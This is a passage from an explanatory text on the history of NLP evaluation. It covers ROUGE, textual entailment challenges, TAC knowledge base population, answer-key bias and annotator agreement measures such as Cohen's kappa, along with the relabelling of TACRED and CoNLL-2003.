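When enough people voted, the number of questions with a median score of zero fell from 22 to 17 for 2003, from 41 to 23 for 2004, and from 44 to 27 for 2005. The weighted scores also matched each assessor's ranking of the systems more closely than NIST's original labels had. Some of that improvement was inevitable, since each assessor's own votes were part of the weights. Lin and Demner-Fushman recommend about five assessors, because adding more made little difference.

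NIST tried the weights at TREC in 2006, alongside the official scores. *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) shows how much the votes varied for one subject, the wedding of Britain's Prince Edward. The location, St George's Chapel in Windsor, was vital in six of the nine sets of labels, and the couple's long courtship was vital in three. One assessor, who labelled the nuggets twice, called the courtship vital only the first time.

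The extra labels took each assessor only a couple of hours. With them, the test found significant differences in 617 of the 1,711 pairs of runs, up from 557 with one assessor's labels. Dang and Lin criticise their own method because the weights describe a "mythical average user" and not any real person. They also scored each response separately against each assessor's labels and averaged the results. The two methods gave almost identical results. TAC used weighted nuggets again in 2008 for questions about opinions in blogs, such as why people like the television programme *MythBusters*.

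### ROUGE

Both the Pyramid method and the nugget method need a person to read every response. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) note in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that researchers often use automatic scores for everyday work because human evaluation is expensive. For summaries, the usual choice was ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin and Eduard Hovy developed in the early 2000s.

ROUGE counts how many of the word sequences in a human reference summary also occur in the system's summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. In its basic form, for sequences of n words:

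ROUGE-n = sequences in the reference that also occur in the system's summary / all sequences in the reference

With several references, the program adds up the counts over all of them. It has no information about what the words mean. Suppose the reference summary of the gas leak is "The gas leak injured no workers on the platform". It has nine words and eight pairs of adjacent words. Two systems each write one sentence:

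| System's summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gas leak injured two workers on the platform | No | 8/9 = 0.89 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Everyone aboard escaped unhurt | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The false summary gets a high score because it differs from the reference by only one word, while the true summary scores zero because it shares no words with the reference. An assessor using the Pyramid method would give the true summary credit for the unit about injuries and give the false one no credit for it.

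More references would help the true summary, since one of them might contain "unhurt", but they would do little to lower the false summary's score. Such errors were probably less of a problem in the 2000s than they look here. Most summarisers then copied whole sentences from the articles, so their summaries were usually true, and the main question was whether they had picked the right sentences. Overlap with several human summaries, averaged over many topics, is a reasonable guide to that.

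However, ROUGE-2 is a coarse measure of summary quality. The best systems built after a leading 2004 system did not differ significantly from each other in ROUGE-2 score, even though a comparison of three of the best found little overlap between their summaries in sentences, words or content units.

### Testing the automatic scores

TAC ran a shared task on scoring summaries with software, called AESOP ("Automatically Evaluating Summaries of Peers"). Groups submitted programs that scored summaries, and NIST evaluated the programs by comparing their scores with a gold standard, the scores its assessors had given the same summaries.

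In 2010, nine teams submitted 24 automatic methods for scoring summaries from the main summarising task, which had 41 runs from 23 teams and two simple baseline systems. Dang (2010), in *Overview of the 2010 Text Analysis Conference*, describes two tests of these methods. The first was whether a method's scores agreed with the assessors' Pyramid and overall responsiveness scores. The second was whether it separated better summarisers from worse ones about as well as the human scores could. The automatic scores correlated highly with the human ones, and some also distinguished between summarisers about as well.

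This was useful to developers who wanted to know whether a new version of a system was better than the old one. But the correlations were calculated from each summariser's average score over many topics, and averaging hides large errors on single summaries. Averaging made a difference even in the TREC 2006 nugget data, where people did all the judging. The weighted and unweighted nugget scores had a correlation of 0.987 for whole runs but only 0.870 for individual questions. A high correlation in AESOP therefore does not show that a program can score a single summary reliably.

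The result also applies only to the kind of system that took part. If an automatic score works because summarisers copy true sentences, it may stop working when they write their own. Celikyilmaz and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which more than 70% of single-sentence summaries by neural systems contained invented information.

ROUGE had nonetheless become the standard by 2010, and reviewers expected papers on summarising to report it, according to Reiter's *NLG Evaluation* (2026). Reiter considers comparison with human references much less useful now. Language models sometimes write better than the people who wrote the references, and a summary that improves on its reference can lose points for being different. Because the models also write fluently almost always, evaluators now look mainly for invented facts and omissions, which word overlap detects poorly. Many researchers have switched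 to using language models as judges, and Reiter complains that they often don't check whether these work for the task at hand. Nuggets are also back in use, and *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes a system in which language models write and match them for a TREC track.

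## Entailment and fact extraction at TAC

An assessor who checks a summary for a nugget must decide whether the summary implies a certain fact, whatever words it uses. People make the same decision when they check an answer against a supporting document, or a machine translation against a human one. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini made this decision a separate task, recognising textual entailment, which they introduce in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). PASCAL, a European research network, ran the challenge three times before NIST made it part of TAC in 2008. The organisers hoped it would lead to entailment "engines" that could serve many applications.

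### Texts and hypotheses

A system receives a text and a hypothesis, usually a sentence each, and decides whether the text entails the hypothesis. Under the 2005 definition, the text entails the hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from it. They may use everyday background knowledge, but every part of the hypothesis has to follow.

These two pairs from the first challenge are in shortened form:

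| Text | Hypothesis | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| American Airlines started to lay off hundreds of flight attendants after a judge turned down a union's request to stop it | American Airlines will recall hundreds of attendants because it is adding flights | No |
| The suspects' gang took part in a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Posadas Ocampo and six others | The cardinal died in 1993 | Yes |

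The second inference is not certain, because the cardinal could have been wounded in 1993 and died of his injuries the next year. The annotators still marked the pair as true, because the guidelines accepted inferences that were very probable. Dagan and three colleagues made this explicit in their 2009 version of the definition: "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most probably true".

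The organisers wanted the pairs to resemble problems in real applications. For the first challenge, annotators drew them from seven settings, including search, question answering, information extraction and machine translation. For question answering, they turned a question and a candidate answer into a statement. In one example from the 2006 challenge, the question was how many inhabitants Slovenia had, and the passage mentioned 2 million inhabitants and 5.5 thousand professional soldiers. "Slovenia has 2 million inhabitants" made a true pair with that passage. Replacing 2 million with 5.5 thousand would make the pair false, but a program that only counts shared words could not detect the difference.

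In 2005 the annotator who created a pair judged it first, and a second annotator judged it without seeing the original context. They agreed on about 80% of the pairs. This was only moderate agreement, since half the pairs were meant to be true and two people guessing at random would have agreed on about 50%. The organisers discarded the disputed pairs, and one of them removed a further 13% that looked controversial. This left 567 pairs for development and 800 for the test. Three participating groups later judged some or all of the pairs themselves and agreed with the key on 91 to 96% of them. The key was therefore reliable for the pairs it contained, but the organisers had already removed those on which readers disagreed. Later research found that such disagreements often persist however many people are asked.

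### Results from 2005 to 2011

Half the test pairs were true, so a system that always answered yes would have an accuracy of 50%. In the first four challenges, the submitted systems did as follows on the yes-or-no task:

| Challenge | Groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16 | about 50–60% |
| 2006 | 23 | 53–75% |
| 2007 | 26 | 49–80% |
| 2008, at TAC | 26 | 46–75% |

The pairs changed each year, so the fall in 2008 does not necessarily mean that systems got worse. The 2005 results were poor. A simple program outside the competition that looked only at word overlap scored 56.8%, and only two of the groups that answered every pair did better. Five systems used logical provers without any clear benefit. Some systems also owed much of their success to pairs from news articles about the same event, where sentences that looked alike usually meant the same thing.

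A second score in 2005 rewarded systems that knew which of their answers were reliable. The scorer sorted a system's n answers from most to least confident and computed:

confidence-weighted score = (1/n) × Σ (correct answers among the first i / i)

The sum runs over every position i. If a system gets three of four pairs right and is least confident about its mistake, it scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4, or 0.94. If it is most confident about its mistake, it scores (0 + 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4, or 0.48, even though its accuracy is the same.

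At TAC in 2008, the organisers divided the "no" answers into contradictions and cases where the text does not settle the question. The best accuracy on this three-way task was 68.5%, and the average was 51%. In *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues describe how the organisers kept both the two-way and three-way versions in 2009 and added a trial task in which systems searched a set of documents for every sentence that entailed a hypothesis.

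Searching became the main task in 2010. For each hypothesis, systems received up to 100 sentences retrieved by a search engine and had to interpret them in the context of the surrounding documents. One hypothesis, that Indian and Pakistani leaders met in April 2005, came from a sentence that placed the meeting two weeks earlier, so a reader needed the article's date, 28 April, to see the connection. Dang reports a best F-measure of 48.01%, against 34.63% for a baseline that relied on the search engine.

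In another trial that year, which came close to what the founders had hoped for, systems used entailment to check facts that other TAC systems had extracted. For the extracted claim that Chris Simcox lived in Tucson, the hypothesis was "Chris Simcox lives in Tucson, Ariz." and the text was the whole supporting document. Accepting every claim gave an F-measure of 16.13%. Since that policy has perfect recall, its precision must have been about 9%, which is the share of claims that were true. The best of three teams reached 25.5%, or 33.07% with a system adapted to the particular kinds of fact, which was still far from filtering the claims reliably.

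TAC held its last entailment challenge in 2011. GLUE, a set of tests for general-purpose language models, later reused entailment data.

### The dispute over the definition

The linguists Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected in 2005 that the challenge had not properly defined what it was testing. They wanted linguistic criteria for the annotators, who should also keep different kinds of inference apart. Three pairs from *Defining Textual Entailment* by Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) illustrate the kinds:

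| What the inference depends on | Text | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the words | John bought a novel yesterday | John bought a book |
| Assumptions about how people write | Most of the passengers in the crash survived | Some of the passengers died |
| Knowledge of the world | There are Algerians in Paris | There are Algerians in France |

The first inference is safe because a novel is a book. The second is weaker because "most survived" would still be true if everyone had survived, although a writer who knew that would normally have written "all". The third depends on knowing where Paris is, which isn't part of knowing English.

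Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, replied that ordinary readers' judgment was the right standard. Manning (2006), in *Robust Textual Inference*, describes the task as drawing conclusions from any text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that requires. He was thinking of applications such as search. Someone who searches for a link between cell phones and male fertility wants to find an article about mobile phones lowering sperm counts, whether the match depends on knowledge of vocabulary or of biology.

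Each position leads to a different answer key. Zaenen and her colleagues' approach needs annotators who can tell an implication of the words from an assumption about the writer, and the key has to record which kind of inference each pair involves. This takes more work, but it can show that a system handles grammar well but lacks knowledge of geography. Under Manning's approach, any careful reader can judge the pairs, which may come from whatever text people use. The resulting score is closer to what an application needs, but it does little to explain why a system fails. Annotators also have no rule for settling disagreements, which is partly why the organisers discarded so many pairs.

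In 2005 Lucy Vanderwende and colleagues at Microsoft went through the test pairs by hand and concluded that an ideal system could decide 37% of them from syntax alone, and 49% with a thesaurus as well. Peter Clark and colleagues examined a quarter of the true pairs from 2007 and found that the vast majority needed substantial knowledge of the world. An answer key restricted to linguistic inferences would therefore have left out most of what applications need, as Manning feared. But annotators can label the kinds of inference without excluding any, so there is still a case for separating them.

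The organisers continued to rely on readers' judgment, although later distinguishing contradiction from lack of evidence made the labels more informative. In *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, Poliak (2020) recommends newer datasets that each focus on a particular feature of meaning, which is close to what the linguists had asked for.

Korman and colleagues accept that the definition should refer to readers, because purely logical definitions include inferences no ordinary reader would make and exclude some that readers make easily. In logic, a contradiction implies everything, and a set of axioms implies theorems that took mathematicians years to prove. Yet logic alone does not allow the inference that someone in Paris is in France.

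Korman and colleagues still object to the wording of the 2009 definition. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" can infer "I am reading something right now", which has nothing to do with lions. A reader may also infer from a sentence's bad grammar that its writer is not a native speaker. They therefore require that a typical reader be justified in inferring what the hypothesis expresses from what the text expresses.

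This excludes both examples, and the word "justified" also affects the answer key. If most readers make the same mistake in reasoning, the 2009 definition counts their conclusion as an entailment and the new one does not. Someone then has to decide which inferences are justified, and in practice that would again be the annotator.

### Linking names to a knowledge base

The original entailment task gave systems the relevant passage. A second TAC track, knowledge base population, required them to find facts in a huge collection of documents and add them to an existing database. The track started in 2009, when sixty teams from 19 countries took part in TAC's three tracks, according to NIST's *TAC 2009 Preface* (2009).

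McNamee, Dang and colleagues explain in *An Evaluation of Technologies for Knowledge Base Population* that the track combined ACE's fact extraction with TREC's question answering. Systems in ACE had not had to handle an existing database or millions of documents, and the question answering tracks had not tested whether systems could distinguish people or organisations with the same name. The new track used 1.3 million documents and a knowledge base of about 818,000 entries from Wikipedia, each with an article and the facts from its summary table.

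The first task was entity linking. A system received a name and a document in which it occurred, and had to return the matching entry in the knowledge base, or "NIL" if there was none. The name "DMC" had at least three answers:

| Context | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| A car company that John DeLorean created | DeLorean Motor Company |
| A rapper in the group Run-DMC | Darryl McDaniels |
| A hospital organisation in Detroit | NIL |

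The Detroit Medical Center had no entry in the knowledge base, so a system that picked the closest match would have attached facts about the center to a carmaker or a rapper. Of the 3,904 queries, 57% concerned something missing from the knowledge base, so a system that always answered NIL would have been right that often.

The best run got 82% right, and the median run 71%. But some names occurred in many queries, and when McNamee and colleagues gave every person, place or organisation equal weight, the median was 68.6% and answering NIL every time scored 67.5%. Systems had particular trouble with nicknames, such as "Iron Lady" for the Ukrainian prime minister Yulia Tymoshenko, and with companies whose subsidiaries had nearly the same name. By 2010 the best system had reached 86%, while people scored about 90% on a sample, according to Dang.

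### Filling slots

In the second task, slot filling, a system received the name of a person, organisation or place and had to find missing facts about it. The 2009 track had 42 slots, such as a person's spouse, schools and employers, or an organisation's founder and headquarters. As in TREC's question answering, each answer needed a supporting document. Assessors also used similar labels, but added "redundant" for answers that repeated what the knowledge base already contained.

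Most slots had no known answer in the documents. For the 53 targets, assessors could confirm a value for only 39 of the 255 slots that take a single answer, and 129 of the 499 that take a list. The 2009 scoring, unlike MUC's, gave credit for leaving such slots blank, so a system that never answered would have scored 0.794, more than the best real system's 0.779. McNamee and colleagues found this somewhat undesirable, but they point out that false entries damage a knowledge base.

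In 2010 the score was an ordinary F-measure, which gave no credit for blanks. Different wordings of the same answer counted as one correct fact, so a system that returned several of them lost precision.

The organisers also added four surprise slots and gave teams at most four days to adapt their systems. Dang's overview lists these F-measures:

| | Regular slots | Surprise slots |
|---|---|---|
| Best system | 65.78% | 69.56% |
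| Second-best system | 29.15% | 33.06% |
| Human annotator | 61.06% | 56.80% |

The best system outscored the human on both the regular and the surprise slots, but the surprise-slot winner was only semi-automatic and took 99 hours. On the regular slots, no other system reached half the human score. Min and Grishman write in *Challenges in the Knowledge Base Population Slot Filling Task* that top systems rarely scored above 30%, so the 2010 winner was an exception.

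The way the organisers made the answer key helps explain why the human score looks low for someone who has no trouble reading the documents.

### An answer key from two incomplete searches

Nobody could read more than a million documents to write a complete key, so the organisers drew on two sources, which Chaganty, Paranjape and colleagues describe in *Importance sampling for unbiased on-demand evaluation of knowledge base population* (2017). Annotators searched the collection by hand for facts about each target, within a time limit. Meanwhile, the participants ran their systems, and assessors judged the answers. The key combined the correct facts from both sources, much as TREC pools the documents that its runs retrieve.

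A person with limited time tries some searches and reads some of the results, whereas a program can process every document. The systems therefore found correct facts that the human annotator had missed, which lowered the annotator's recall. An F-measure of 61.06% would mean a recall of 44% if everything the annotator returned was correct. If precision was higher than recall but not perfect, as one would expect of a careful person in a hurry, recall was between 44% and 61%.

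The systems also missed answers. Min and Grishman devoted a whole analysis to those from 2010 that a manual search found but no system did. Combining the two sources gives a better answer key than either alone, but it still lacks any fact that both missed. Even the human's measured recall is probably too high, because the scorer compared the human's answers with the known facts rather than with all the facts in the collection.

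### The penalty for finding something new

As with TREC's pools, an incomplete key does most harm to systems that come later. Suppose the key lists three employers for a politician: a bank, a newspaper and a university. A new system returns the bank, the newspaper and a law firm. The politician did work for the law firm, but neither the annotators nor the earlier systems had discovered this. If there are no other employers, the scores are:

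| | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the key | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Against the truth | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.86 |

The law firm, the system's best discovery, lowers its precision and adds nothing to its recall. If the system had left the firm out, its precision against the key would have been perfect. Chaganty and colleagues use the same fractions in their own example.

To measure the effect, they applied Zobel's test, team by team, to the 2015 evaluation, which had 70 runs from 18 teams. Without the answers that only their own team had found, the top 40 runs lost a median of 15.5 F-measure points under the official scoring.

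Much of this loss came from the rules on evidence. The official score required a system to identify the passage where it had found a fact, so a known fact from a new passage also counted as wrong. Developers often used a more lenient score that accepted a known fact whatever the evidence, and with that score the median loss was only 2.05 points. But the lenient score would accept a report of Carrie Fisher and Debbie Reynolds arriving together at an awards show as evidence that they were mother and daughter.

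A loss of two points was larger than any gap between neighbouring systems in the ranking, the widest of which was 1.5 points, and larger than the typical gain from a new method, which was about one point. A developer could easily make a real improvement and see the score go down. Developers could avoid this only by entering the official evaluation, which could mean waiting a year to find out whether an idea worked.

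The bias also affects programs that learn from the key. If they treat everything outside it as false, they learn to reject correct facts of the kinds that earlier systems missed. Chaganty and colleagues write that after nearly ten years the best automatic systems still scored under 36%, while people scored over 60%, though they evidently leave out the 2010 winner. This gap is consistent with the worry but doesn't prove it, because the task may also simply be hard. TACRED, a large training set based on this task, had a separate problem with wrong labels.

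### Judging new answers on demand

Reading every document would remove the bias, but Chaganty and colleagues estimate that it would cost about $15 a document, or $1.35 million for a collection of 90,000. Checking an answer a system has already found costs only about 18 cents. They therefore propose having online workers judge a sample of each newly submitted system's answers. Judgments of earlier systems' answers remain useful wherever those answers overlap with the new system's.

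The old and new judgments cannot simply go into one average, because some kinds of answer will be overrepresented. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, corrects for this by giving each judgment a weight:

estimated precision = (1/n) × Σ f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here n is the number of judged answers, and f(x) is 1 if answer x is correct and 0 otherwise. p(x) is the probability of drawing x at random from the new system's output, and q(x) is the probability of drawing it by the method that produced the sample.

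Suppose a new system returns 100 answers, 80 of which an older system also returned. Workers have already judged 20 of the shared answers and found 15 correct. They now judge all 20 new answers and find 10 correct. A plain average gives 25/40, or 0.63, which is too low, because the new answers make up half the sample but only a fifth of the output. The formula gives each shared answer a weight of 1.6 and each new one a weight of 0.4, so the estimate is:

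(15 × 1.6 + 10 × 0.4) / 40 = 0.70

For recall, workers mark every fact in a random sample of documents to estimate the share of all true facts that at least one system has found. The method then multiplies this by the share of those found facts that the new system found. If all the systems together found 40% of the facts and the new one found half of these, its recall is 20%.

Chaganty and colleagues tested the method 500 times on the 2015 data and found no bias. Reusing old judgments narrowed the typical 90% confidence interval for precision from 0.14 to 0.06. They then evaluated three versions of a system on documents from 2016. Marking up 100 documents cost about $2,000, and judging 500 answers from each version cost about $150.

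| Version | Official precision and recall | On-demand precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 47.6%, 11.0% | 74.7%, 5.8% |
| Rules and a simple classifier | 35.5%, 18.4% | 54.7%, 7.6% |
| Both, with a neural network | 26.3%, 27.0% | 34.0%, 9.8% |

The three versions ranked in the same order by F-measure in both evaluations, so the official key was enough to identify the best one. The absolute scores were very different. Recall fell because the sampled documents contained facts that no earlier search had found. Precision rose partly because the new method sampled each system's own output, while the official one used targets chosen by annotators.

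Even the new recall figures may be too high. Chaganty and colleagues had three workers mark the names of people, places and organisations in each document, and kept the names that a majority had marked. On ten test documents, this recovered only about 78% of the names that expert annotators had marked, although 92% were found by at least one worker. A fact about someone whose name was left out could not enter the sample, so no system could lose recall by missing it.

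## Turning several annotators' judgments into one answer key

Combining several people's work by majority vote takes little effort, but it can discard correct answers, as it did with names in the knowledge base study. For its most careful answer keys, MUC had a person compare two annotators' versions and decide what to keep. This step, called adjudication, comes near the end of a longer process.

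The organisers first draft guidelines, and a few annotators try them on sample texts. Where the annotators disagree, the guidelines are often vague, so the organisers revise them and run another trial. At MUC-6, trials like this led the organisers to drop two of the planned tests. Two people then annotate at least part of the real data independently, and the organisers measure how well the two agree before someone settles the differences. Users find mistakes in the key after its release, sometimes for decades.

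### The MUC-5 microchip key

Will's *Comparing Human and Machine Performance for Natural Language Information Extraction* describes how four analysts made the key for MUC-5's English articles on microchip manufacturing. They had six to thirty years' experience as analysts but no expertise in making microchips, so a specialist came to their meetings to settle technical points. The rules for filling in the templates grew to 40 single-spaced pages.

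For each test article, two analysts filled in the templates independently. One of them then received both versions and produced the final key. This compromise took less work than the method used for the joint venture articles, where a third analyst had adjudicated.

Will distinguishes errors from legitimate differences. An analyst who overlooks a fact, forgets a rule or mistypes a word has made an error. But two careful analysts may read an ambiguous sentence differently, or differ in how much they are willing to infer from it. Seeing a second version helps an adjudicator catch errors, but when the difference is legitimate, the adjudicator has to choose one reading or list both as alternatives.

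To see how much each version influenced the key, all four analysts filled in templates for 120 of the articles. These are the error rates when the scorer compared their versions with the final key:

| Who wrote the version | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The analyst who later made the key | 15.5% |
| The second analyst, whose version the key's maker saw | 27% |
| Analysts whose versions the key's maker did not see | 37.4% |

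The adjudicators evidently changed much of their own work and drew on the second version, but they still favoured their own, partly because they usually edited it instead of starting again. A different adjudicator would probably have produced a noticeably different key.

### Settling hard cases by rule

When annotators keep disagreeing about the same kind of case, the organisers usually write a rule for it. In Sundheim's description of the MUC-6 rules, "American" and "Republicans" do not count as names. CoNLL-2003, a widely used set of news articles for testing name recognition, bases its guidelines on MUC's but adds a "miscellaneous" category that includes such words. Ignoring "American" is therefore correct in MUC-6 but an error in CoNLL-2003.

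Rücker and Akbik (2023) had to make similar choices when they relabelled the CoNLL-2003 articles for *CleanCoNLL*. They label every named airport as an organisation, even in "the flight to Atlanta", where many readers would think of the city. They also mark time zones such as "GMT" as names, but not physical units. Other rules would have been just as reasonable, but a fixed rule lets annotators label consistently. A system that labels Atlanta as a place in that phrase then loses credit.

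To that extent, the guidelines define what the test measures. A high score for recognising names means that a system finds what counts as a name under the guidelines.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Suppose that they label 100 items "yes" or "no" as follows:

| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 85 | 5 |
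| A says no | 5 | 5 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 items, so their raw agreement is 0.90. But each says "yes" 90% of the time, and two people who did so at random would both say "yes" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and both say "no" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a chance agreement of 0.82.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. With A_o for the observed agreement and A_e for the agreement expected by chance:

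κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Kappa divides the annotators' improvement over chance agreement by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

The score is low for two people who agreed nine times out of ten, but A said "no" to ten items and B agreed on only five of them. If "no" is the interesting answer, for example because it marks a rare kind of event, these annotators are not finding it reliably. If they had agreed on 45 "yes" and 45 "no" items and split the other ten evenly, their raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Artstein and Poesio defend this behaviour in their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, on the grounds that when one label is very common, people can agree often without being able to tell the labels apart.

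Researchers have not settled how high kappa should be. Landis and Koch's scale, which is popular in medicine, calls values from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". Most language researchers adopted a stricter convention from content analysis, in which values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Klaus Krippendorff, who had proposed the lower limit very cautiously, later treated 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose. Artstein and Poesio call the choice "little more than a black art". The agreement between the annotators in the example is moderate on the medical scale but below the 0.67 limit used in content analysis.

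Artstein warns in a separate chapter that an overall agreement coefficient can also hide differences between items, labels and individual annotators, and recommends using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject a set of guidelines.

### Why agreement does not show that the key is right

Measuring agreement tests whether other people could reproduce the annotation from the written guidelines. Krippendorff therefore wanted at least three annotators, working independently, with instructions fixed in advance. Language researchers often add rules as they go, use long-term collaborators as annotators, or let annotators discuss difficult items. Any of these can raise agreement for reasons that are not in the guidelines. The MUC-5 analysts met regularly to discuss problems, so some of their consistency may have come from understandings they never wrote down.

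Even independent annotators can agree on a wrong answer. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice. Low agreement is evidence of a problem, since either some annotators are mistaken or the labels do not suit the data, but high agreement rules out only some of the ways a key can be wrong.

Agreement is also a poor guide to whether a program can learn from the data. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta in which programs learned well from very noisy labels as long as the disagreements followed no pattern. Patterned disagreements caused trouble even when agreement was high, because a program can learn the pattern too.

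### People graded against the key

To find out how good a system is, researchers often compare its score with a person's. Will had to decide which key to use for this, because the best-qualified people to write it were the analysts he wanted to grade. He tried four methods:

| Key used to grade each analyst | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Keys by all four analysts, including the one being graded | 25.3% |
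| Keys by the other three | 29.8% |
| Only keys in which the analyst had no part | 33.2% |
| Keys by a fifth analyst, who maintained the rules | 28.3% |

The third method is the fairest, although its error rate of 33.2% is high for experienced people who had practised the job for months. The three best systems had error rates of 62%, 63% and 68% on the same articles. Will concludes that machines were still far from high-quality extraction on difficult texts, but close enough for practical use if the customer chose the text and task carefully.

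Researchers sometimes treat a person's score as a human ceiling, the highest score that a system can meaningfully reach. This is reasonable when the main obstacle is ambiguity in the text, which a better system could not remove. But the ceiling depends on which person is scored. Marsh and Perzanowski list MUC-6 results for names in which the two annotators' scores were further apart than those of the first- and sixth-ranked systems.

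An equal total can also hide different mistakes. The best system's total was almost the same as the better annotator's, but Sundheim gives separate error rates for each type of expression:

| Type | Annotator | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 6% | 10% |
| People | 1% | 2% |
| Places | 4% | 6% |
| Dates | 8% | 3% |

The system was worse than the annotators at every kind of name and better only at dates, so it would be wrong to conclude from the totals that it recognised names as well as a person. Some of the annotators' errors with dates were oversights, and others came from forgetting the guidelines. For example, one rule required "fiscal 1993's second quarter, ended Aug. 1" to be marked as a single expression, but an annotator marked two.

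A system can score higher than the rate at which two annotators agree, so that rate is not a true ceiling. Suppose each annotator labels 95% of items correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on only about 90% of the items (0.95 × 0.95), but a system that made no mistakes would agree with each of them on 95%. A score above the human agreement rate therefore does not require superhuman ability and may only mean that the system makes fewer careless mistakes.

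### TACRED

TACRED takes its sentences from TAC's knowledge base evaluations of 2009 to 2014. Each of its 106,264 examples marks two expressions in a sentence, and a system must choose one of 41 relations between them, such as a person's employer or birthplace, or "no relation". Online workers labeled the examples. TACRED's makers checked 300 of them and judged 93.3% of the labels correct, although the workers' agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.54.

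By 2020 the best systems had stalled at an F-measure of about 71.5%. In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) investigated whether the systems or the labels caused this. They ran 49 systems on the data and selected the examples that at least half got wrong. Trained annotators then relabelled these examples, and a third person settled disagreements.

Annotators changed 960 labels in the test set, almost exactly half of the difficult examples. The original key listed Havana as Alan Gross's place of residence because of a sentence about his arrest at Havana airport. It listed no relation between Benjamin and Michael Chertoff, even though the sentence called them cousins. With the new labels, the 49 systems' average F-measure rose from 62.1% to 70.1%.

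The gain may be somewhat too large, because Alt and colleagues mostly looked for errors in examples where systems had lost credit. They also checked 427 examples where at least 39 systems had matched the original label, and changed 8.9% of those labels. Systems had been getting credit for matching these mistakes, and many similar cases presumably remain in the part of the test set that nobody rechecked.

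Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, went further and relabelled the whole dataset. Their workers had to score perfectly on a test, and one sentence in five was a hidden check with a known answer. Kappa rose to 0.77, and the new labels differed from the old in 23.9% of sentences.

That is hard to reconcile with the original finding that 93.3% were correct. Chance in a sample of 300 would explain only about three percentage points. A more likely reason is that Stoica and colleagues also changed what several labels meant. Their workers could not tell whether "a company from Chicago" had its headquarters there, so they redefined the relation as having any branch or office in a place. This made the label easier to apply consistently, but less useful for finding a company's headquarters.

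The two relabelling projects also disagree with each other. For a sentence that describes a man as a "native of Potomac", Alt and colleagues accept both birthplace and residence, while Stoica and colleagues have a rule that "native" never indicates residence. So 23.9% should not be taken as the share of labels on which the original workers misread the sentence.

The rise in scores also has several causes. The F-measures of three systems rose by an average of 14.3 points, but Stoica and colleagues had also retrained the systems on the new labels and removed about 13,700 confusing sentences. On the relations whose definitions had not changed, the strongest system, SpanBERT, scored 75.0% with the old training and test data. Switching to the new test data raised this to 78.9%, and retraining raised it to 84.9%, so much of the improvement came from better training examples.

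The new labels could also change how systems compared. On relations between two people, PA-LSTM scored ten points higher than C-GCN under the old labels but one point lower under the new ones. Overall, C-GCN led under both, by 0.1 points with the old labels and 0.9 with the new.

### CoNLL-2003

Researchers still use the CoNLL-2003 articles, which contain about 35,000 names, to test new methods, including large language models. Many of the errors in the original answer key involve companies and sports teams. The key labels the company William Hill as a person, and it often labels a country's name as a place when the article is about the country's football team.

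Several groups have corrected the test set. *CrossWeigh* (2019) had two people check every sentence and corrected 186 of them, or 5.4%. In 2020, Reiss and colleagues found that 7.5% of the test labels were wrong. Rücker and Akbik changed 9.4% of the test labels and 7.0% of the labels in the whole collection.

They started from the 2020 version and used links to Wikipedia to check each name's type. For instance, a name linked to the Chinese national football team should be labelled an organisation. They then trained a program on most of the articles, had it label names it had not seen in training, and inspected every case where it disagreed with the key. In the first round, they changed 521 of the 1,020 flagged labels, so the old key was right about as often as the program. Two annotators checked these cases independently, agreed on only 79.3% of them, and then refined the guidelines.

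The share of labels counted as wrong again depends on the annotation rules. At one stage Rücker and Akbik had changed 14.9% of all labels, because their method classed "Italian" as an organisation when it referred to Italy's football team. They then restored the original rule, which puts such adjectives under "miscellaneous", and the figure fell to 7.0%.

After the corrections, the best systems reached an F-measure of 97.1%. On the original data, 47% of the answers counted as errors were actually correct, compared with 6% on the new data. Developers study errors to decide what to fix, so they were spending almost half their effort on mistakes in the key.

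By 2024 the test set had several competing corrections, which themselves needed adjudication. *CoNLL#* (2024) compared three corrected versions, decided between them where they differed, and fixed errors that all three had missed.

### Why errors matter more near 100%

In 1993, checking the answer key made little difference to the scores of the best MUC-5 systems. Will scored the top three against the adjudicated key and then against the analysts' unchecked first versions. The average error rate was 66% with one key and 67% with the other. Will explains that the systems' output was so far from both keys that it differed from each by about the same amount. He expected the difference in scores to grow as systems improved.

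Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a key are wrong, and that a system's own mistakes are unrelated to the key's and never match them. The system then earns credit only when both it and the key are right:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of counted errors where the system was right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 97% | 92.2% | 62% |
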